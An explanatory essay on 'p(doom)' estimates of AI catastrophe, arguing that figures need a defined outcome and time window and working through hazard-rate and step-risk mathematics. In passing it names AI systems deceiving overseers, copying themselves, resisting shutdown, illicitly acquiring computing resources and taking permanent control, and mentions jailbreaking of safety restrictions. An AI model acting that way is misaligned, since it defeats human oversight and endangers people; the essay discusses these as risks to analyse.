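# Why a probability of AI catastrophe needs a time window

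## What does a p(doom) figure say, and what does it leave out?

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People usually give it as a bare percentage. Heads of AI companies, prize-winning computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have given figures ranging from zero to above 99%.

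The fears behind these figures vary. People could use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI could begin to improve AI faster than anyone could follow, until it became superintelligent, or far more capable than the best humans, and nobody could control it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report from September 2026, described "doom" as a catch-all for these paths.

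The probability of catastrophe also depends on the length of the period it covers. A 10% chance in the next ten years is a very different belief from a 10% chance in the next thousand, but most p(doom) figures don't specify a period.

### History of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members like to reason in explicit probabilities. Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested attention-seeking as one possible reason. Tyler's targets included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written about threats to civilization in general, so "doom" there meant the end of the world from any cause. Later users narrowed it to AI.

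The term p(doom) stayed among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers for more than a decade. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn the public about AI. That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) presented it as a morbid question that people in tech were asking each other.

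General news outlets began covering p(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compared it with a nearly identical warning from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributed the difference to timing, since by 2026 large majorities of Americans already opposed having an AI data center nearby, and added that the size of an audience is no evidence that a warning is true. By October, Harford (2026),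 in *The problem with P(doom)*, was calling the term "suddenly mainstream".

### What the percentage means

P(doom) expresses how strongly someone believes that doom will happen. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* explains that a person with a p(doom) of 0.1 thinks doom is 10% likely. A bet makes this more exact. Imagine a ticket that pays £100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 10% likely would regard £10 as a fair price for the ticket. A person can hold a probability in this sense without measuring anything, and two people with the same evidence can hold different ones.

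In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that p(doom) is not a statistic but "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of aviation records, whereas AI has never caused an extinction from which anyone could calculate a rate. That description is right, but it doesn't make the number meaningless, because people have to act on uncertain beliefs whether or not they have data, and a percentage is one way to state such a belief. The percentage alone gives no evidence for the belief, however. A listener who hears 10% from a famous researcher learns what the researcher thinks, but not why. Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, then added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

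People also interpret the same percentage differently. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash.

With ordinary forecasts, people can check who tends to be right. A forecast *resolves* when someone can settle it as true or false. Harford takes the requirements for this from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Nobody can settle an expert's warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", because it doesn't define a crisis or give a deadline. Once enough forecasts have resolved, about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gave a 10% chance should have happened.

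Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of human extinction. Nobody would be left to confirm the forecast if it came true. But if people are still alive when the deadline passes, a forecast of extinction by that deadline was false. Their survival is only weak evidence against someone who gave extinction a 10% chance, since that person gave survival a 90% chance. A forecast without a deadline can't be checked even this way.

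### What a bare figure leaves open

Someone who says only "10%" has not said which outcome counts, what the estimate assumes, or by when the catastrophe must happen.

*Disambiguating Doom*, a 2010 LessWrong post, separated five things that people might mean by "doom", among them the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of a large part of the future's value. Its examples show that one can happen without another. A nuclear war could kill billions and humanity could still recover, and a permanent dystopia could ruin the future without killing everyone.

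The 2026 discussion is just as loose about what "doom" means. Shendruk defines it as extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Ronacher (2026), in a programmer's blog post titled *P(doom)*, took that figure to be the probability of "something bad happening". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, borrowed the title from the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks to ask what could possibly be similarly bad to extinction. The usual answer is a permanent loss of control, but readers could not tell that from Marks's phrase.

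Isaac King made the general complaint in a January 2024 LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, and a reader added an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose power to AI. Bob replies that his is about 5% and that AI is worth the risk, but he means extinction. He thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose power and sees that as an acceptable consequence of building AI. Alice leaves thinking that Bob puts the chance of losing power at 5%. They agree about what will probably happen and disagree about whether it matters, but neither can tell this from the other's number.

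Assumptions can do as much damage. Many estimates are conditional: they give the probability of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence, or *if* someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual work. If catastrophe can come only through superintelligence, the two kinds of estimate are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence).

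Two people can report the same p(doom) but disagree about how dangerous it would be to build superintelligence. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone ever builds it and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, which gives a p(doom) of 10%. Another person is certain that superintelligence is coming and thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe once it arrives, so their p(doom) is also 10%. They might vote differently on a ban, because only the second person thinks that building superintelligence would probably go well.

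An estimate also depends on how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger, and on how far the speaker defers to others. Hinton has given two figures at once, more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% with everything considered.

The last thing to specify is the *window*, the period within which the catastrophe must happen to count. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" as two things people mean by the same term, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. The Spectator uses "the coming decades". People who repeat a figure can also drop or change its window. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's statement about the next decade, which runs to 2036, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the window from ten years to about four.

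Two people who both say 10% may disagree widely. Suppose the first means that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and the second means that AI will either kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, at any time in the future. The wider outcome includes the narrower one, so the first person must give it at least a 10% chance, and probably gives it much more. The second person might give extinction by 2036 a one in a thousand chance.

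### Wikipedia's list

After Hubinger's figure went viral, Ronacher looked up p(doom) on Wikipedia, which has a table of named people and their percentages. In late 2026 the table has 39 rows. The investor Marc Andreessen is at 0% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is as high as 99.999999%. Only four rows have a note giving a time window for the catastrophe.

| Person | Figure | Window in the note | Outcome in the note |
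|---|---|---|---|
| 15, a software engineer | under 1% | by 2100 | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | within the next decade, from 2026 | human extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | within the next 100 years | none |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | within ten years of building powerful AI | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future |

Even these four are hard to compare. The windows differ in length by a factor of ten, and Christiano's begins at an event that has no date yet. The outcomes and assumptions also differ. For example, the figure in 15 allows for humans stepping in to prevent the worst.

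The other 35 rows contain unbounded estimates, or probabilities with no end date. The note on Bengio's 20% gives a decade for the arrival of human-level AI but no time limit for the catastrophe. Several notes qualify the estimates in ways unrelated to time. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50%, but only if someone creates superintelligence. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gives 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom".

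Some of the 35 may well have named a period that the table omits. The article cited for the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% has "this century" in its headline, but his row doesn't include it. The table's "Date" column can't fill the gap, because it is meant to show when the estimate was made, not when the window ends. The column is also blank in nine rows. For Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, it gives May 2025, although the cited interview appeared in May 2011. If Legg had said "within ten years", a reader counting from the table's date would put the end of the window fourteen years too late.

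### Should people stop using the term?

King thinks so, and not only because of the ambiguity. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so combining the two gives them an easy reason to dismiss both. Quoting a high figure has also become a sign of belonging to a group, and outsiders mock it. King advises describing the exact event to people who understand probability, and telling everyone else in ordinary language that AI is risky.

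A speaker can define "doom" in a sentence. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) specifies in an opening parenthesis that the risk in question is extinction by AI, not extinction in general. The parenthesis defines the outcome but doesn't include a date.

King and the people who would rather define the term both want a clearly specified event, or nearly so, but they disagree about whether the short name is worth keeping. Defining the term is good advice for a careful speaker. It helps less with figures already in circulation, because a definition is useful only if it appears with the number. In Wikipedia's table, four of the 39 entries include a time window.

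Even a vague question about p(doom) can reveal a large disagreement. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said less than 0.01%, and the physicist Max Tegmark has said more than 90%. Different definitions are unlikely to explain that whole gap, so the two probably disagree about the risk itself. Many of the listed figures are between 5% and 20%, and different definitions could explain all of the variation within that range.

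Even when a speaker keeps the same outcome, assumptions and beliefs, their probability differs for each deadline. Harford reports an example from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people, a disaster well short of extinction, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

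## How does the risk grow as the window gets longer?

The *cumulative probability* of a catastrophe, written P(T), is the chance that it has happened by time T, counted in years from now. P(T) can't fall as T grows. The futures in which the catastrophe has happened by 2046 include all those in which it has happened by 2036, plus any in which it happens between those dates, so anyone who says 10% by 2036 and 8% by 2046 has made a mistake.

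This holds for estimates that a person makes at one time, from one set of evidence. Someone who today says 10% by 2046 might hear good news and in a few years say 5% by 2046, without contradicting themselves.

P(T) can climb steadily, level off early or jump. Which of these it does depends on when the danger comes.

### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate*, written λ (lambda), is the risk per unit of time, given that the catastrophe has not yet happened. For example, the risk for 2040 applies only to futures in which humanity gets through 2039 without a catastrophe.

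*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a paper on whether anything, from a computer file to a civilization, could last forever, calculates the chance of surviving several years by multiplying the chances of surviving each year. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The risk over two years is therefore 1.99%, slightly less than 2%, because the second year's risk applies only to the 99% of futures that survive the first.

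The general formula comes from shrinking the year to an instant. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving to time t, so that S(t) = 1 − P(t). Over a very short interval dt, the chance of catastrophe for those who have survived so far is λ(t) dt. So

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ(t) dt).

This means that S falls at the rate λ(t) × S(t), and that its natural logarithm falls at the rate λ(t). Survival is certain at the start, so S(0) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Adding up the falls from now until T gives ln S(T) = −∫λ(t) dt, where the integral runs from 0 to T. Hence

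P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt).

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718. The integral, called the *cumulative hazard*, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate. The formula is standard in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Actuaries use it for human deaths, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses it for rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them.

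The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this calculation to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − exp(−0.12), about 11%. The calculation can also be reversed to find the cumulative hazard from a probability. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period of very fast progress, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.386.

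Averaged over the 18 months, this is a rate of 0.92 a year, which gives a 60% chance of catastrophe within one year, not 92%. A hazard rate is more like a speed than a probability, and it can be greater than 1.

### A constant rate

If the rate never changes, the area under the graph is λ times T, and the formula becomes P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT). A constant 1% a year gives

- 9.5% over 10 years
- 18.1% over 20 years
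- 25.9% over 30 years
- 63.2% over 100 years.

The second decade adds 8.6 percentage points and the third adds 7.8. The third adds less because the catastrophe is more likely to have already happened before that decade begins. The risk during the third decade is no lower for people who reach it.

If the rate is constant, P(T) approaches 100% as the window grows, however small the rate is, and Eubanks notes that the probability of lasting forever is exactly zero. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers humanity staying on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. With a risk of r in every century, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^10,000,000. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, r must be below about two in a million. Thorstad objects that a change in the risk over a billion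 years can sound tiny but require an enormous change in the risk per century.

The same arithmetic applies to much shorter periods. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading AI company, for example at 1% a month. Gan studies a cap of about this size. A company that stayed at 1% a month would create an 11% chance of catastrophe within one year, 45% within five and 70% within ten. Whether such a cap is strict depends on how many months companies remain at the limit.

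The Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed a constant yearly chance of human extinction, which is a convenient simplification. A constant rate is a strange assumption for AI, though, because AI systems and people's defenses against them are both changing quickly.

### A falling rate

Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, so it is 0.5% after 20 years and 0.25% after 40. The rate after t years is λ(t) = 0.01 × 2^(−t/20).

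The probability of catastrophe is now 13.4% over 20 years, compared with 18.1% at a constant rate. Over 100 years it is 24.4%, and extending the window to all time raises it only to 25.1%. The total hazard over all time equals that of about 29 years at the starting rate, a measure Eubanks calls "years at risk".

A falling rate gives humanity a chance of lasting forever only if it falls fast enough. A rate of 1/(100 + t) also starts at 1% a year, but it takes a century to halve and another two centuries to halve again. The area under its graph grows without limit, although more and more slowly, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. The formula reduces to P(T) = T/(100 + T), which is 50% after 100 years and 91% after 1,000.

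Eubanks uses a set of hard drives to show how something could survive forever. Each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and every year the owner replaces the failed drives and adds one more. The data is lost only if all the drives fail in the same year, which becomes less likely each year. The data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, but only if the drives fail independently. If there is also a fixed yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a giant comet, the chance of lasting forever drops to zero.

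Whether the risk from AI would fall toward zero therefore depends on what dangers remain after people have dealt with the obvious ones. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives two general reasons why new technology can lower risk: it can bring forward technical solutions, and it can make societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. A more specific hope is that AI systems with good goals, once they control most resources, could prevent any rogue system from gaining power.

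A pessimist can reply that an AI system might start with good goals and lose them later, or that someone might steal it or tamper with it. People would then have to guard against these failures forever, as they guard nuclear weapons, and some risk would always remain. Over a century this disagreement may hardly matter, because a remaining risk of 0.01% a year adds up to only about 1%. Over 10,000 years, the same annual risk adds up to 63%.

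### An uncertain rate

A person may not know what the rate is. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is dangerous, with a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, and that it is harmless, with a rate of zero. The cumulative probability is the average of the two possibilities:

P(T) = ½ × (1 − exp(−0.02T)) + ½ × 0.

This gives 16.5% over 20 years and 43.2% over 100. As the window grows, P(T) approaches 50%, which is the probability that AI is dangerous at all.

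If the rate could be either 2% or zero, the correct method is to work out the probability of catastrophe for each rate and then average the probabilities. Putting the average rate, 1%, into the formula for a constant rate gives too high an answer. Over ten years the error is small, 9.5% instead of 9.1%. Over 100 years the formula gives 63.2%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

The long-run answer depends heavily on whether the person takes seriously the possibility that the rate is exactly zero. Schultheis and colleagues consider someone who spreads their belief smoothly over all positive rates, using a curve called a gamma distribution. With one choice of settings, the average rate starts at 1% a year and P(T) is T/(100 + T), the same as for the slowly falling rate above. P(T) approaches 100% as the window grows because this person thinks the rate may be extremely low but has no doubt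 that it is above zero, and any constant rate above zero eventually leads to catastrophe.

### A one-time transition

Many people who worry about AI don't picture a steady yearly risk. They expect one dangerous event, the creation of superintelligence, which will go well or badly. For them the natural formula is

P(T) = F(T) × q,

where F(T) is the probability that the transition has happened by time T, and q is the probability that it goes fatally wrong. This is the earlier equation for conditional estimates with a date added. It assumes that a failed transition leads to catastrophe almost at once, and that q is the same whenever the transition comes.

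Suppose Ana and Ben both give an 8% chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years. Ana thinks the transition is 80% likely to happen in that time and 10% likely to be fatal. Ben thinks it is only 20% likely to happen but 40% likely to be fatal. The products are the same:

- Ana: 80% × 10% = 8%
- Ben: 20% × 40% = 8%.

If Ana and Ben both believe the transition is certain to come eventually, their probabilities move far apart over longer windows, with Ana's levelling off at 10% and Ben's at 40%. A survey covering only the next 20 years would record them as agreeing.

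Some estimates, like Paul Christiano's, use a window that starts when someone builds powerful AI. These estimates are close to q and leave out F(T). Ana's estimate for that window would be 10% and Ben's 40%, so their disagreement would be obvious.

Ben might also think that a later transition would be safer, because researchers would have longer to prepare. Then q depends on the date, and Ben has to add up the risk period by period. If a transition within the next 20 years is 40% likely to be fatal and a later one is 20% likely to be fatal, the total for all time is 20% × 40% + 80% × 20%, or 24%.

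### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation, and its total depends on how long the situation lasts. A *step risk*, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from a transition and disappears once the transition is over.

Bostrom's example of a state risk is a soldier who looks over a parapet while an enemy sniper is watching. The longer the soldier looks, the greater the chance of being shot. Most natural risks to humanity are also state risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* page points out that a large asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, if nobody deflects it. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield. Running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, because the number of mines underfoot is the same.

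Bostrom thought that the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the jump took milliseconds or hours. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk rises sharply when someone creates superintelligence and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent any others.

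*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the arrival of superintelligence to surgery on a heart patient. Without the operation, the patient has a small but growing risk of dying each day. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, many healthy years follow. Bostrom admits that superintelligence could arrive through a series of advances and gradual deployment rather than in a single moment.

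A step risk needs a window even though q, the risk in the step itself, doesn't build up with time. P(T) still grows as the window gets longer, because the step is more likely to have happened by 2100 than by 2030. Ben's probability therefore rises from 8% to 40% without any change in how dangerous Ben thinks the transition is.

AI could also create both kinds of risk at once, and Gan's model includes both. A model that is already in use may turn against its developers' intentions, and every month of use gives it another opportunity. That is a state risk. Training a more capable model, with properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk, and Gan measures it per unit of capability gained. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the two:

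cumulative hazard = (state hazard added up over months) + (step hazard added up over gains in capability).

Suppose, for illustration, that the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard for all the progress up to some level of capability is 0.2. If developers reach that level in 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe on the way is 32%. If they take 36 months and do nothing useful with the extra time, the total state hazard doubles to 0.36, the step hazard stays the same, and the probability rises to 43%.

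Slower development is safer only if people use the time to reduce the hazards. In one of Gan's scenarios, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops new models at the original pace. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

### Surviving part of the window

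Suppose someone gives a probability for the next 20 years, and ten of those years pass safely. The probability for the rest of the window follows from the definition of conditional probability. If humanity has survived to time t, the chance of catastrophe by a later time T is

(P(T) − P(t)) / (1 − P(t)).

The numerator is the probability that the catastrophe happens between t and T. The division excludes the futures in which it happened before t, since people at t know it has not happened yet.

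At a constant rate of 1% a year, the probability of catastrophe is 9.5% over 10 years and 18.1% over 20. After ten safe years, the probability for the remaining ten is (18.1 − 9.5)/(100 − 9.5), or 9.5%, the same as for the first ten. Schultheis and colleagues note that only a constant rate has this property, which statisticians call *memorylessness*. Someone who believes the rate is constant can say "18.1% in the next 20 years" every year for life, but has to lower a forecast of "18.1% by 2046" as 2046 approaches, because less of the window is left.

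If the rate halves every 20 years, the risk is 13.4% over the first 20 years. For people who survive those years, the risk over the next 20 is 7.0%, because the world has become safer.

The probability can also fall when the world is no safer than before. In the earlier example, AI is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 2% a year or zero. If AI is harmless, humanity is certain to survive the first 20 years. If AI is dangerous, the chance is 67%. Survival is therefore some evidence that AI is harmless, and the probability that it is dangerous drops from 50% to 40%. The risk for the following 20 years is 13.2%, compared with 16.5% for the first 20. After a century without catastrophe, the probability that AI is dangerous would be 12%.

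Learning that humanity had survived the window would affect Ana's and Ben's risk estimates very differently. Ana expects humanity to survive the 20 years in 92 of 100 possible futures. In 72 of those, the transition has happened safely, and in the other 20 it is still to come. She puts the risk in the transition at 10%, so two of those 20 later end in catastrophe, and the remaining risk is 2 in 92, or 2.2%. Ben also expects survival in 92 futures, but in 80 of them the transition is still to come. He puts the risk at 40%, so 32 of those 80 later end in catastrophe, and the remaining risk is 32 in 92, or 35%.

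In practice, they would probably also know whether superintelligence had arrived. If it had arrived and gone well, both would put the remaining risk at zero. If it had not arrived, Ana would put it at 10% and Ben at 40%, and they would have learned nothing over the twenty years about how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Converting a figure from one window to another

People often want to compare a probability for ten years with one for 20 or 100. Researchers in health economics make such conversions routinely. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of ways to prevent blood clots after joint replacements, uses two formulas. A probability P over t years becomes a yearly rate, r = −ln(1 − P)/t, and the rate becomes a probability for the new period, 1 − exp(−rt), where t is now the new length. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities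 in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay in children, combines them in one step:

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability)^(new length / old length).

A 10% chance over ten years becomes 1 − 0.9², or 19%, over 20 years. Over one year it becomes 1.05%.

The review also states that the formula applies only if the hazard rate stays constant. A single percentage for a single window can't show whether it does. All the rows below start from 10% over ten years.

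| How the risk behaves | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | All time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles every 20 years | 10% | 22.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant rate | 10% | 19.0% | 65.1% | 100% |
| Even chance of a constant rate or zero | 10% | 18.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Rate halves every 20 years | 10% | 16.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| One-time transition, certain to come within ten years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

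Someone who gives a 10% probability of AI catastrophe within the next ten years must give at least 10% for any longer window starting today and at most 10% for any shorter one. Getting a more precise figure for another window requires an assumption about how the risk accumulates over time.

In some fields, people can check the assumption of a constant hazard rate against data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes such a rate to explain why AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. If the rate is constant, a system should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. Researchers can test this by running the system on many tasks of each length. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so the curve of risk over time has to come from an argument about how and when AI would cause the catastrophe.

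Asking people for a probability over a second window helps if the two windows differ enough in length. At 20 years, the probability under a constant rate differs by only one percentage point from the probability under an even chance of either a constant rate or no risk. Most people couldn't distinguish so small a difference in their own beliefs. At 100 years, the difference is about 20 points.

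## What does a probability with no end date mean?

A person who says "my p(doom) is 20%" without a deadline may be making a claim about the whole future. The meaning of that claim depends on which event they mean and on what else could happen first.

### Two readings

On the widest reading, the claim is that humanity will end at some time, for any reason, which is close to certain. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in about a billion years Earth will probably be too hot for complex life. Descendants living around other stars could last far longer, but galaxies will eventually run out of gas to form new stars, and under known physics nothing can live without usable energy. None of this involves AI, and a person who gives a 20% probability of AI catastrophe can't mean the claim in this sense.

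On a narrower reading, the probability is the chance that AI will ever end humanity, before anything else does. This chance can be well below 100% only if the hazard rate falls fast enough or another outcome ends the danger first, such as a different disaster or people finding a way to make AI permanently safe.

Suppose the hazard rate for an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and permanent safety arrives at a rate of 3% a year, until one of the two happens. At any moment safety is three times as likely as catastrophe to come next, so the eventual probability of catastrophe is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the two rates are a and b, the probability of catastrophe within T years is

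P(T) = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)T)).

With these numbers, the probability of catastrophe over ten years is 8.2%. Dividing both rates by ten leaves the eventual probability at 25%, because safety is still three times as likely to come first, but lowers the ten-year probability to 1.0%. Two people could therefore agree exactly on an unbounded estimate while one thinks the coming decade is eight times as dangerous as the other does.

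Many people who give a bare figure probably mean something shorter than all time, such as their own lifetime. Listeners can only guess.

### A claim that survival can't refute

The prediction "AI will kill everyone at some time" could come true on any day, but it can't be proven false while people are alive. If humanity survives 2050, the catastrophe could still come in 2051 or any later year.

Skeptics have the opposite problem, because a p(doom) of 0% with no end date could turn out wrong but can never be confirmed. However long people survive, their survival doesn't prove that AI will never kill everyone.

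A forecast of permanent loss of control is harder still to settle, because nobody could fully confirm it either. If AI systems took over in 2040, people in 2041 might know that they had lost control, but not that they would never get it back. The deadline in "a permanent loss of control by 2040" limits only when the takeover must happen, so people could still wait indefinitely to see whether it lasts. To settle the forecast, they would need a testable substitute for permanence, such as humans being unable to overrule or shut down AI systems for ten years.

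Evidence can still bear on a claim that nobody can refute. Decades of safe experience with superintelligence would be a good reason to lower an unbounded estimate, though the speaker would never have to admit a mistake.

### The comparison with the halting problem

A LessWrong contributor compares p(doom) with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a million steps might stop on the next one. Similarly, the claim "AI will eventually kill everyone" would be confirmed if it happened, but human survival up to any given date can't refute it because AI could still cause extinction later.

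Humanity's potential is permanently lost if there is some time after which humanity *never* recovers. Suppose a researcher simulates a million possible futures and counts how many end in doom. The computer has to stop each simulation at some point and classify it. Any rule for this will get some futures wrong, because a civilization that looks finished in year 10,000 might recover in year 10,001. The researcher can reduce the errors only by building more assumptions into the rule. According to this argument, a precise percentage would therefore reflect those assumptions rather than the actual chance of doom.

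The comparison is right about what people can observe, but it doesn't make undated probabilities meaningless. Turing proved that no single procedure can tell whether each possible program will stop, but people can still prove that a particular program never stops, such as one that only prints the number 1 over and over. Similarly, people might understand a particular danger well enough to know that it had passed.

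An event with no deadline can even have an exact probability. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1, bets £1 at a time and wins 60% of the bets. Let x be the chance of eventually going broke. There is a 40% chance of losing the first bet and going broke at once. Otherwise the gambler has £2, and to go broke must fall from £2 to £1 and then from £1 to nothing, each with probability x. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

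The solutions are 1 and 2/3. A gambler who wins more often than not has some chance of never going broke, so the chance of ruin is exactly 2/3, even though no spectator could ever confirm that the gambler was safe forever.

Nobody knows the odds with AI. According to the LessWrong argument, a theory in which AI kills everyone and a theory in which institutions keep it safe may fit everything seen so far equally well. One reader replied that aliens who had never experienced a meteor strike could still use physics to predict the result if they saw a Moon-sized meteor heading for their planet. The author agreed about the meteor, but answered that people who disagree about AI have no shared theory to predict from.

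That is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, but it applies to "10% by 2036" as much as to "10% eventually". A deadline lets people check an estimate later without giving them more evidence now. As a remedy, the author proposes that both sides agree in advance on an earlier warning event, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources by itself, and on how each would change its estimate if that happened.

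### Ord, Yampolskiy and Mostaque

Toby Ord has given one probability of existential catastrophe for the next hundred years and another for humanity's whole future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the first at 1 in 6 from all causes, the largest of which is AI, at 1 in 10. Ord counts a collapse with no recovery and a permanent dystopia as well as extinction, though 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* describes the 1 in 6 as the chance of humanity "being extinguished".

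Ord guesses that humanity has about a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential over the whole future. The death of the last stars wouldn't count as a failure if humanity had already had the long future open to it.

Together, the two figures show that Ord expects the risk to fall after this century, which neither figure shows alone. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the total would pass one half within four centuries and reach 84% within ten. Ord puts the total for all time at only about half, so the risk must fall steeply. He expects this because he thinks humanity may learn to take such risks seriously.

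Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has also given two probabilities: about 12% for doom, and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. That leaves at most about three percentage points for extinction after 2050 and for futures in which AI takes permanent control without killing everyone. One LessWrong reader thought this was far too little, and gave 10% for extinction by 2050 but 60% for doom overall.

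Roman Yampolskiy is one of the few people who have asked for a time window. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization, and Yampolskiy replies, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggests a hundred years. Yampolskiy then argues that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

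This argument covers an unlimited future, and it doesn't justify near-certainty within a century. Even if some risk will always remain, a constant risk of 0.1% a year amounts to only 9.5% over 100 years. To reach 99.9% in that time, the risk would have to be 6.7% every year, starting now. To reach Yampolskiy's higher figure of 99.999999%, it would have to be almost 17%. A probability that high also leaves only a one in 100 million chance for all the ways humanity could get through the century, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence.

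The higher figure comes from a March 2024 post on X that mentions no time period, and an argument about perpetual safety supports that figure better if it has no end date. Yampolskiy may have other reasons to expect disaster soon.

Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, is unusual in saying openly that his estimate has no time window. In 2024, he said that "given an undefined time period", it's a coin toss whether systems more capable than humans wipe everyone out. His statement appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

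In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Shapira later asked for the figure again. Mostaque repeated 50% and explained that the outcomes are "very binary". But two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, since a lottery ticket either wins or loses and usually loses. Mostaque expects AI to take off within the next few years, which indicates when the danger begins but not when it would be over.

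Mostaque said the estimate would fall if a new model withstood Pliny the Liberator, who is known for quickly getting around the safety restrictions on AI systems. So even an estimate with no end date can come with a test, although this one would test one model's defenses rather than the forecast.

### Windows that start at an event

An *event-relative window* starts at an event instead of today. For example, when an interviewer asked Shane Legg in 2011 about the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year after something like human-level AI.

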